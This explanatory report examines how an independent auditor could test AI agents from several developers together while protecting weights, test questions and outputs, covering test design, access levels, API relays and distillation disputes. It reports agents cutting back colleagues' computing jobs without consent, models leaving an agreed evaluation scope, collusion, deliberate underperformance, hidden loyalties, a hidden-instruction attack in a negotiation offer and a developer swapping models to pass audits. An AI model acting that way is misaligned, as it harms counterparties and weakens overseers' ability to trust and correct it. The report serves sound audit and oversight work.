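# Confidential facilities for auditing several developers' AI models together

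## Why test several developers' models together, and what each party needs to protect

A joint audit is a test in which an independent auditor runs AI models from two or more developers together. The developer of a model is the company that trained it and owns its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so developers guard them closely. This is the main obstacle to joint audits, because the models have to run together somewhere and no company will hand its weights to a rival. Several technical arrangements could let the models interact while each developer keeps its secrets. Most trials of these arrangements have involved one developer and one evaluator, so the claim that they would work for several developers at once is partly an inference.

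Purchasing illustrates why someone would want to test several developers' models together. Suppose a retailer buys goods through an agent, which is a model that acts through software tools on someone's behalf. The retailer's agent runs on a model from company A, the manufacturer's selling agent on a model from company B, and the haulier's agent on a model from company C. The three agents exchange messages until they agree on price, quantity and delivery. Walmart already automates one side of such negotiations, using agents from the firm Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026).

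Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew the demand for a product, the seller did not, and the two bargained over a quantity and a payment. Some faults depended on how strong a model was, and a company's own tests would probably reveal them. For example, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest accepted none. How the two sides divided the gains depended much more on the opposing model. When the leading models of two companies bargained, swapping the buyer and seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. As a seller against other companies' models, Google's leading model kept 48% of the gains and Alibaba's kept only 27%, despite being highly capable.

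Liang and Xu didn't need a confidential facility because the models they used were already on the market. Before a release, however, Company A cannot get the versions that B and C plan to ship next. It can test its model against copies of itself, but that doesn't show how the model behaves with other developers' models. It can instead rent access to B's and C's current models, but then every message from its unreleased model passes through a rival's servers, where the rival could keep a copy.

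### Evidence from groups of agents

Two studies from autumn 2026 give good reason to think that groups of agents fail in ways that single agents do not. Neither study tested models from different developers in the same group.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders on the same tasks. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had a safety goal (catch at least 95% of cases) and a cost goal, and no program could meet both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's. On another task, recommending news articles while keeping out misinformation, the same model had a gap of 3 points, the smallest of the five models tested. Even a developer working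 only with its own model therefore cannot predict how a team of agents will behave from how a single agent behaves.

Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own module, tested the whole program less often, and were less likely to fix a harm they had noticed. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker on the news task. Appointing one agent as safety lead and giving the team a written safety specification mostly closed the gap. Each team ran on a single model, and all the models were Anthropic's.

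*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator agent acting for all users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for merging code before a deadline. Teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting, but the gap varied widely. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another reached 30% of the best attainable value, while the coordinator reached 64%. In the easier version of the clinic setting, teams running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra came within a point of the coordinator.

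The five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, but each team ran on a single model. The OpenAI and Alibaba agents shut down or cut back a colleague's computing jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while the Opus 5 agents never did. This difference suggests what might happen in a mixed team, but Paliskara and colleagues did not test both kinds of agent on a shared budget.

Direct evidence on mixed groups is more limited. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), all six mixed teams, five of which combined different model families, coordinated worse than the same models did in unmixed teams. The effect was small. Coordination fell by an average of 3.3 percentage points, with ten runs for most teams, and five of the six teams came within 0.8 points of their baseline on total score.

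In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, including some negotiations with different models as buyer and seller. They found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, so one unreliable participant can mislead the rest. When the instructions encouraged collusion, some buyer models colluded in almost every market while others consistently refused. No buyer model colluded without such instructions. This suggests that it matters which models take part, although the researchers could not fully separate a model's effect from that of the software around it.

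Harm can also occur without any failure of cooperation. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that an adversary can combine two individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither completes reliably alone. A safety test of either model by itself could miss this risk.

There is strong evidence that groups of models behave differently from individual models, and suggestive evidence that groups from several developers behave differently from groups from one. The clearest numbers come from the bargaining study and concern money more than safety. Safety behaviour probably depends on the counterparty too, but this is a guess until someone tests it.

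### The parties and their secrets

A joint audit has at least four kinds of party: the developers, the auditor, the host and the chip maker.

Developers have the most to lose. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a developer may want to hide: the weights, the architecture (the model's internal layout), training methods and data, the procedure for generating answers, and the details of its safeguards. A developer may also hide which version is being tested, since it could submit one version for evaluation and sell another. Developers also need to protect what their unreleased models can do, because a rival that finds out early gains months to respond. And every developer fears an embarrassing finding, especially when the same document shows that a competitor did better.

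The auditor is the independent party that designs the tests and reports the findings. It mainly needs to protect its test questions, which lose their value once a developer trains on them. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" question set, because questions sent to a company's servers may leak. Questions about subjects such as cyberattacks or biological weapons can be dangerous in themselves. Auditors also have reason to hide their methods and scoring, because a developer that knows them could train a model to behave differently under test. Bucknall and colleagues recall the Volkswagen cars whose software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and changed the engine's behaviour.

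The host owns or physically controls the machines on which the audit runs. It brings few secrets of its own, but without special protection it could read everyone else's, and it would take much of the blame for a leak. The chip maker supplies the processors and usually takes no part in the audit. Some arrangements rely on its hardware to keep the host from reading other parties' secrets, and in those, one flaw in a chip could expose every developer at once.

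### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues give this conflict a precise form for one developer and one evaluator. Let P(D) be the information that developer D wants to keep from auditor A, and N(A) the information that A needs from D. A privacy problem exists when the two sets overlap:

P(D) ∩ N(A) ≠ ∅

The problem is mutual when the developer also needs information that the auditor protects, so that P(A) ∩ N(D) ≠ ∅. An auditor that wants to study a model's internal workings needs information the developer hides. The developer wants assurance that the auditor stays within the agreed limits and handles material securely. The obvious way to get that assurance is to watch the auditor work, but this reveals the test questions. "Information" here includes data, models, methods and assurances.

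A double-blind evaluation removes the worst of the conflict by hiding the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial of this method by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined. The trial worked, but it involved one developer and one evaluator, and it used a public model and public questions in place of secret ones.

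For a joint audit the definition has to stretch. Let n developers bring weights W₁, …, Wₙ and let the auditor bring tests E. The facility computes a result

R = f(W₁, …, Wₙ, E)

and each party receives only its agreed part of R. In the purchasing case, company A might learn how often its own model signed a loss-making contract, the auditor might see the scores of all three models, and the public might get a summary. The privacy requirement is that A ends up knowing its own weights, its part of R, and whatever follows from those, but nothing more.

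When several developers' models are tested together, each developer has to protect its model from competitors. A rival has the staff, computers and motive to exploit even fragments of a stolen model, whereas an outside evaluator has little commercial use for one. Negotiations between models also expose information, because each message from developer B's model is an input to developer A's model. If A runs its model on its own servers, it can record everything B's model writes.

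Parties could also collude. One developer could press the auditor, which depends on developers for access and income, to pass on a rival's scores. The host might have a business partnership with one of the developers, or train models itself. An audit with one developer and one auditor involves only one pair of parties. With three developers, an auditor and a host, there are ten pairs, and each developer faces 15 possible combinations of the other four parties. The requirement therefore has to hold for coalitions too, so that parties that pool what they have learn only what follows from their own inputs and their own parts of R.

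Even then, R itself can reveal a secret. Suppose the auditor publishes only the average rate of loss-making contracts across the three models, each tested equally often. A and B know their own rates, so if they pool them, they can work out C's by subtraction without breaking into anything. The parties have to take this kind of inference into account when they agree on R's contents, before the test begins.

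Bucknall and colleagues mention the option of using a neutral intermediary that can see the whole evaluation. This is simple, but all the rival developers would have to trust the same intermediary with everything.

### Seven security risks

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the dangers of letting outsiders test closed models into seven categories. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The paper covers access by outside evaluators, so the hypothetical examples below apply each category to a joint audit.

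| Risk | Meaning | Example in a joint audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy of a model, by copying its weights or by training another model on its outputs | Company A stores every message from B's model over thousands of test negotiations and trains its own model on them |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one | An engineer from A, called in to fix a crash, reads B's configuration files |
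| Model manipulation | Someone alters a model, for instance by planting a hidden trigger | A bribed employee of the host tampers with C's weights so that C's agent concedes too early and fails the audit |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Crafted inputs get round a model's safeguards | A's selling agent hides instructions in an offer, and B's buying agent reveals its price limit |
| Accidental exposure | An error releases sensitive material | The auditor sends all three developers the full results file instead of their own parts |
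| Credential compromise | An attacker uses stolen login details | One stolen auditor password opens the test accounts at three companies |
| Access persistence | Access continues after the authorised period | C leaves the programme, but its engineers' accounts still work when A and B bring newer models |

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model's capabilities for real-world harm, as an outcome of these seven risks rather than a separate category. They name competitors as likely attackers for model theft, capability reconstruction and model manipulation. Competitors would have to break into an ordinary evaluation, but they are participants in a joint audit. A joint audit also puts several companies' secrets behind the same passwords and procedures, which makes the auditor and the host more attractive targets for other attackers.

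### Three technical routes

The simplest way to test several developers' models together is to leave each model on its developer's own servers and have the auditor relay messages between them through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. This is a form of structured access, in which someone uses a model through a controlled interface without having its weights. It usually gives the auditor black-box access, which shows only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, and white-box access shows everything, including the weights.

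Another option is to bring the models together inside secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs). These are hardware-isolated parts of a computer whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Using them to protect data during processing is called confidential computing. Before sending its weights, a developer can ask for an attestation, a hardware-signed statement that lets a remote party check which code the enclave is running. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

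In the cryptographic approach, the parties compute on encrypted or divided data, so no machine outside a developer's control holds its weights in readable form. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another, and homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data without decrypting it. A zero-knowledge proof has a narrower purpose, which is to show that a statement is true, for example that a score came from a particular model, without revealing anything else.

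Whichever route the parties choose, the findings still have to leave the facility. Egress control is the set of rules and filters that determine what information may leave, and it enforces the agreement about who learns which part of R.

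## Specifying the test: model combinations, number of runs and depth of access

Before anyone connects a model, the developers and the auditor have to agree on the scenario, the exact models and versions, the tools each agent can use, the outcome to measure and the access each measurement needs. These choices also determine how much the facility has to protect, because a test that needs only prices and messages exposes far less than one that needs a model's internal signals.

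### Fixing the set-up

The specification for the purchasing test, in which one agent buys, one sells and one arranges haulage, should give the agents' instructions word for word, because small changes can reverse a result. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid collusion brought competing sales agents' prices down almost to the cost of production. The specification should also describe the agents' memory, tools and surrounding software, which can affect results. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), prices depended on the model, its instructions, how sellers deployed it and which rivals they faced.

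The closest precedent for a test with four developers is Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek ran four competing firms, which set prices over 200 rounds without communicating. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, 20 times each, and needed only the public APIs.

The parties should choose the outcome measure carefully, as one result shows. When OpenAI's model ran all four firms, the average price was 2.62, well above the 2.05 that a monopolist would have charged. So many customers left that profits fell below the competitive level, and an auditor looking only at profits would have mistaken this for healthy competition. The parties should settle the measures and the threshold for failure in advance, since afterwards each developer will have a reason to prefer whichever measure makes its own model look best.

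Model versions are harder to hold constant. Lee collected the data on two consecutive days and could not rule out that a provider had changed its model overnight. For the mix of Google's and OpenAI's models, the collusion index (0 for competitive profits, 1 for monopoly profits) rose from 0.05 on the first day to 0.65 on the second. With 11 mixes to compare, the rise may be due to chance, but an auditor using public APIs cannot check whether a model changed.

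### How many episodes a full test needs

Any of the four models can fill each of the three roles, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 assignments. Four of these use one company's model in every role, and the other 60 mix developers. Of those 60, 24 use models from three different companies (4 × 3 × 2) and 36 give one company two roles. Treating assignments with the same models in different roles as equivalent would be unsafe, because the split of gains changed substantially when Liang and Xu swapped buyer and seller.

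An episode is one complete run of the scenario, from the first message to a deal or a breakdown. Suppose that a serious failure occurs in one episode in 1,000, independently of the others. The chance that n episodes all pass without it is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that number must be no more than 0.05:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The auditor therefore needs 2,995 episodes per combination, or 60 × 2,995 = 179,700 for the 60 mixed combinations. Finishing in 20 working days would mean running almost 9,000 episodes a day. The auditor still has to work out how much hardware time this would take.

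The 95% applies to each combination separately, so if all 60 had the fault, the auditor should expect to miss it in about three. To have a 95% chance of catching it in all 60, the auditor would need 7,062 episodes per combination, or 423,720 in total. If a combination runs for 2,995 episodes without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000, but not that the failure never happens.

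The episodes also have to be independent. Lee's experiment used 176,000 model calls, but successive rounds of one market closely resemble each other, so Lee counted each run as a single observation. The resulting 220 observations were enough to reveal large differences between mixes, but would have had only a 20% chance of including a failure that occurs in one run in 1,000.

### Testing a sample of the combinations

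Software engineers face the same problem when a program has too many combinations of settings to test them all. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies their solution to machine learning. The tester chooses a small set of combinations that still includes every pair of settings, on the grounds that high assurance does not require exhaustive testing.

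For the purchasing test, 12 combinations are enough to cover every pair of different companies in every pair of roles. In this table, the rows show the buyer's model, the columns the seller's, and the cells the haulier's.

| Buyer | Seller A | Seller B | Seller C | Seller D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | D | B | C |
| B | C | – | D | A |
| C | D | A | – | B |
| D | B | C | A | – |

For example, the only combination with A as buyer and D as haulier has B as seller. At 2,995 episodes each, the 12 combinations require 35,940 episodes, a fifth of the full total.

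This design should catch faults that come from one model or from a pair. Lee found a fault that came from one model. Prices settled in 102 of the 120 runs without OpenAI's model, but in only 11 of the 100 runs with it. Each company's model appears in nine of the 12 combinations, so a similar pattern would be easy to see.

The sample may miss faults that occur only when three particular models fill particular roles. If all 60 mixed combinations are equally likely to contain such a fault, the sample has a one in five chance of including it. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) reports the view that covering pairs is not enough for mission-critical software, where some failures need four to six factors to coincide. The purchasing test has only three roles, but the wording of the instructions, the tools and the level of demand are factors too.

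Lee's results also give a reason to doubt that tests of pairs predict how larger groups behave. The collusion index averaged 0.92 in markets shared by Google's and Anthropic's models and 0.36 across the six two-model mixes, but it was 0.02 with all four models together.

Sampling also makes a fault harder to trace. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2021) warns that this type of test set does not guarantee that the tester can identify a fault's cause. If the combination of buyer A, seller B and haulier D fails, the cause could be a single model, any pair of them, or all three together. The auditor would have to swap one model at a time and run more episodes.

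Another way to reduce the number of episodes is to look only for more frequent failures. Detecting a failure that occurs once in 100 episodes with the same confidence takes 299 episodes, or 17,940 for all 60 combinations. A sensible compromise would be to run the 12 sampled combinations in full and the other 48 for 299 episodes each, for a total of 50,292. The auditor could then run more episodes for any combination where something looked wrong.

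The tests also have to be repeated whenever one company releases a new version of its model, because the old results no longer apply to the 36 of the 60 mixed combinations that include it.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels, AL1 to AL3, for the access one developer gives one evaluator. The last column of the table applies them to the purchasing test.

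| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Question it could help answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Outputs and written reasoning; earlier training versions; versions without safety training; safety filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Do the agents drive prices up, and who gains? |
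| AL2 (grey-box) | Also log-probabilities (how likely the model was to produce each word), sampling controls, further training on the auditor's data, safety-filter responses | Also tool configurations, settings used in operation, methods of internal tests | How close did an agent come to accepting a harmful deal that it refused? |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it works), gradients (how small changes would alter its output), full access to safety filters | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, design of the agent software | Were two agents deliberately coordinating? |

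The first two levels give evaluators at least 20 working days for testing, and AL3 gives them more. The 20-day minimum comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out what its signatories must provide to outside evaluators. In practice, testing periods have been shorter. Charnock and colleagues note that external evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

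A contract should name the signals as well as the level, because the labels are not yet standard. Charnock and colleagues include a model's raw written reasoning in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues place it in AL2. Developers may also grant different levels. If developer A allows AL3 and developer B only AL1, the auditor can examine A's model for signs of deliberate coordination but has to judge B's by its behaviour.

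Deeper access can sometimes replace repeated runs. If a failure depends on one decision, such as whether to accept an offer, log-probabilities may reveal a one-in-1,000 chance of the wrong answer without thousands of episodes. This works less well for failures that build up over a long exchange, because every message changes what follows.

### What outputs can and cannot show

An auditor can detect a price spiral from outside, given the prices, the costs and a benchmark for competitive behaviour, all of which AL1 provides. The models' written reasoning adds little. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared what nine models wrote about their pricing with how they behaved. In markets with three firms, GPT-5's account of which rivals it was responding to matched its behaviour better than any other model's, yet the model still kept prices above the competitive level. Lee and Park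 conclude that auditing price outcomes should remain the main safeguard.

It is harder to establish whether two models meant to coordinate, because they may never write it down. In one environment from *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. On other tasks, detectors that read the activations of four open-weight models separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly.

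Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, give reason to doubt that these detectors detect intent. In earlier tests, all the colluders and none of the honest agents had been told to collude, so a detector could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that were told to collude but refused. Rose and colleagues' detector could not distinguish these agents from the colluders.

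Mohsin and Rahman's own best detector scored a perfect 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text. A version trained on agents' free choices scored 0.73 and caught 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This suggests that a decision to collude leaves a trace in the activations, but the evidence is too weak to support an accusation against a company's model. Detection was nearly perfect when the researchers had trained the goal into the weights, so internal signals may be more useful for finding hidden goals than for judging a single negotiation.

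### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known argument against relying on outputs. No one can test every possible input, so black-box tests can miss rare failures and hidden triggers, and they don't let the auditor separate the model from the filters around it. White-box access would let the auditor search for weaknesses more efficiently, study the mechanism behind a failure and use further training to bring out dormant abilities.

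Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access carries less risk than deeper access and shows how the system would behave in practice. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access may be the minimum and still be too little for some questions.

Later experiments partly support each side. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box methods missed a model's hidden loyalty when the auditors did not know whom the model served. But in *AuditBench* (2026), where an AI investigator looked for behaviours that researchers had hidden in models, the best black-box tools beat every white-box tool. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*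 (2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that underperform on purpose. Several white-box methods looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were underperforming on purpose, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform in a real audit.

White-box access gives the auditor more options, but current tools do not reliably turn them into findings. None of these three experiments involved models from several companies working together.

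Developers' main objection to deeper access is security. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and activations and gradients make the model easier to reverse-engineer. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. This risk is central in a joint audit, because the same people would study rival models side by side.

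Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can run white-box tools through an interface that prevents copying of the weights, or work in a secure room under a legal agreement. Charnock and colleagues think such safeguards already make AL2 feasible. But as of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, so the developers' concern about AL3 has not been tested in practice.

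AL1 is probably the right starting point for a first joint audit. It covers prices, losses, broken promises and most other harms that a customer would notice. The auditor could then ask for deeper access to answer a specific question that the outputs did not answer.

### Stand-ins, released models and unreleased models

The parties could avoid much of the security problem by testing less sensitive models. They could replace the proprietary models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, or test released proprietary models through public APIs. They need a confidential facility only if these options are not good enough.

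There is a good case for testing open-weight and other released models instead of unreleased ones. Open-weight models give the auditor white-box access from the first day and let other researchers repeat the test. Released models are also the ones that customers' agents encounter, and Lee's experiment shows that one researcher can test four companies' models together without the companies' cooperation. Companies release models at different times, so company A's next model will mostly interact with models from B, C and D that are already on the market. A test of four unreleased models might therefore examine a combination that never occurs in practice. Charnock and colleagues add that a model can change significantly in the last 20 working days before release, in which case even a confidential test would examine the wrong version.

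Stand-ins may behave differently from the models they replace. In Lee and Park's markets, all three proprietary models kept profits above the competitive level, while five of the six open models drove profits below it. An auditor relying on those five would have missed the problem. Those models were small, though, and stronger open models are now available. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared 18 models as teammates and found that open-weight models generally trailed closed ones, but the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat five closed models.

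Models of similar ability may behave differently. Lee chose the cheapest model from each of the four providers, and the share of a monopoly's extra profit that they gained by colluding still ranged from zero to 79%. Auditors can use stand-in models to show that a type of failure exists and to debug the test, but not to determine how often company A's model will fail.

Testing released models solves that problem but has other drawbacks. Harm may already have begun by the time the auditor finds it. Public APIs limit the number of requests, which matters when a test needs tens of thousands of episodes, and a public product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do. The case for a confidential facility is therefore strongest for failures that would be serious, hard to reverse after release and specific to the new model. Released models are probably enough for testing routine commercial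 faults.

### Judging whether the test is valid

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* lists five criteria for test environments: they should be scalable, high-fidelity, externally valid, safe and secure, and reproducible. No choice of models satisfies all five.

Open-weight models do best on reproducibility, because their weights stay the same, and they are cheap enough to run in large numbers. They do worst on fidelity, or capturing how the most advanced agents behave. The Foundation invites research on whether smaller models trained to imitate advanced ones could be faithful proxies. Released models have high fidelity, but a provider can change or withdraw them before anyone repeats the test. A confidential facility could keep exact copies of unreleased models for a second auditor if the developers agreed to leave them there.

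The safety of the test depends on the agents' tools as much as on their models. The purchasing agents should trade with simulated money and have no access to real suppliers, whichever models they run on.

External validity means knowing which real conditions the results apply to, and it is the hardest criterion to meet. Three agents negotiating over one simulated delivery may behave differently from thousands that deal with one another every day and remember past bargains. The specification should therefore state the conditions the test covers, such as the number of agents, the length of the exchange and the range of prices. After release, the auditor could compare the failure rates from the test with those in records of real negotiations, if the companies using the agents agreed to share the records.

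## Testing through the developers' own APIs

In the simplest joint audit, each model stays on its developer's servers. The auditor runs a relay program that passes messages between the companies' APIs, supplies the simulated tools and keeps the log. Lee did this with released models without needing permission, but testing unreleased models requires the developers' cooperation.

An episode of the purchasing test would go like this:

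1. The relay sends the buyer's instructions to company A's API, with a list of the tools the agent can use.
2. A's model replies with a message to the other agents or with a tool call, such as a request for stock levels. The relay answers tool calls itself, from an invented database.
3. The relay logs the reply, the time and the model version. It removes anything the other agents shouldn't see, such as the model's written reasoning.
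4. The relay sends the message to company B's API, together with the seller's instructions and the conversation so far.
5. The haulier takes its turn through company C's API, and the cycle repeats until the agents make a deal or reach the message limit. The relay then scores the outcome.

The relay should have no route to the internet except the companies' APIs, and each developer should switch off built-in tools such as web search. Instructions alone may not keep agents inside a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute began a cybersecurity evaluation in which models from OpenAI and another company went outside the agreed scope. OpenAI reports 19 such events, two of them by its GPT-5.6 Sol, although the prompt specified which networks were in scope.

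### Terms to settle with each developer

Anyone can open an account to test a released model. To test unreleased models, the auditor needs a private account from each developer and should store the passwords separately so that one theft doesn't expose every account. Anthropic and OpenAI have already given a government tester, UK AISI, more than this, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

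The auditor also needs versions of the models with fewer safeguards. A safety filter can cut off a negotiation halfway, and the auditor then can't tell what the model would have done next. The auditor should also test the ordinary versions, since customers will use those. All the developers should remove the same kinds of safeguard, or B's model may look safer than A's only because B left a filter on.

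Rate limits, which cap the number of requests an account can make, determine how long the audit takes. The sampled plan for four companies has 12 combinations and 35,940 episodes. If each agent sends ten messages per episode, the relay makes 1,078,200 calls, or 269,550 to each developer. Over 20 days that is about 13,500 calls a day per developer, or nine a minute around the clock. If an API doesn't store the conversation between calls, the relay has to resend all of it each time, so later messages cost more than early ones. Each mixed episode runs only as fast as its slowest participant, so a low limit at one company can delay the others.

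Version pinning is a developer's commitment to serve one named version throughout the audit. It should cover the system prompt, sampling settings and safety filters as well as the weights. Lee could not tell whether a model had changed overnight, and version pinning is the obvious remedy.

A retention limit requires each developer to delete the audit's traffic after a fixed period, and the contract should also forbid training on it. The auditor can't verify from outside that a developer keeps either promise. The limit also doesn't stop an engineer from reading the traffic before it is deleted.

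### Who can read a message

Suppose A's model, acting as the buyer, offers to take 400 units at £12 each if they arrive by Friday. The message starts as readable text on A's servers, next to the buyer's instructions and secret price limit. Encryption protects it on the way to the relay, but the relay has to decrypt it to log it and pass it on. The relay then encrypts it again and sends it to B. B's servers decrypt it because B's model needs the text to reply, which leaves B with a copy of something A's unreleased model wrote.

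| Party | Weights | Test content | Models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Its own | Instructions and tool results for its own agent | Everything its model sends or receives |
| Developer B | Its own | Instructions and tool results for its own agent | Everything its model sends or receives |
| Auditor | None | Everything, including the scoring | Everything |
| Cloud provider running the relay | None | Everything, in principle | Everything, in principle |
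| Cloud provider running A's model | A's, in principle | Whatever A can read | Whatever A can read |

A cloud provider controls its machines and could in principle read their memory, though its contract would forbid this. A developer that rents its servers already takes this risk with its weights, and the audit does not increase it. The auditor's cloud provider is a new risk, because it could read the questions and every company's outputs in one place.

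This arrangement hides the weights from the auditor and from rivals, but it is not a double-blind evaluation. In one episode, developer A sees only the buyer's side. Over the 12 combinations, A's model plays each role three times, so by the end A has seen the instructions for all three roles. The auditor can keep the scoring rules secret and change the products and prices between episodes, but a developer that reads its logs will understand the scenario well enough to train for it.

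The relay could remove names to hide which company's model is on the other side, but this probably wouldn't work for long. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that was right about 98% of the time when identifying which of several models had written a text. Short bargaining messages contain fewer clues than ordinary answers, but A would have thousands of them. The relay could have another model reword each message, but the auditor would then be partly testing the rewording.

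### Why rivals' outputs are sensitive

Outputs are valuable because another company can train a weaker model on them, which is called distillation. In 2026, distillation became the subject of a dispute between the United States and China.

In February, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to Chinese labs, and Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

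The most detailed accusation came in September, in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024. They allege, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Their account of DeepSeek is inconsistent. They date its extraction for the R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it used includes GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025.

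China rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry said distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American companies that have distilled Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

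The US agencies accept part of the Chinese defence. They agree that distillation can be legitimate, but object to its scale and to the breach of the companies' terms of use. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that AI companies and open-source groups commonly distill other models, and that the American developers face lawsuits over copyrighted work in their own training data. Who is right matters little for a joint audit, because both governments treat a strong model's outputs as useful training material, and an API relay delivers those outputs to competitors.

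In the 12-combination plan, A's and B's models appear together in six combinations. If every agent sees every message, A's servers would receive 179,700 messages from B's model, more than the number of queries in the attack on Gemini. These would all be short messages about deliveries, so they would be poor material for training a general model. They could still help A copy a strong negotiator, and A would learn from them how good B's next model is before its release.

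The agencies' advice to developers could also distort audit results. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, comparing activity across companies and subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. Hsiao (2026) notes in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the developer would not tell the user. An audit account is new, runs at full speed and works with several companies at once. If a developer's detection system wrongly flagged it as a distiller, the auditor would record the altered answers as the model's normal behaviour. Developers can prevent this by exempting the account, but only if they know which account is the auditor's.

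### Checking which model answers

A developer that recognises the auditor's account could connect it to a safer model than the one it sells. It could also use the model it sells for most messages and a more careful one for those that look like a test. The auditor sees only text, so it can't tell directly which model replied. This is the same problem as with the Volkswagen cars, except that the developer wouldn't need software to recognise the test.

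Most research on model substitution concerns resellers that charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a survey in which about 45.8% of the unofficial APIs tested failed an identity check. That rate is weak evidence about developers' own APIs, where the motive for substitution would be to pass an audit rather than to save money, but the detection methods could apply to both.

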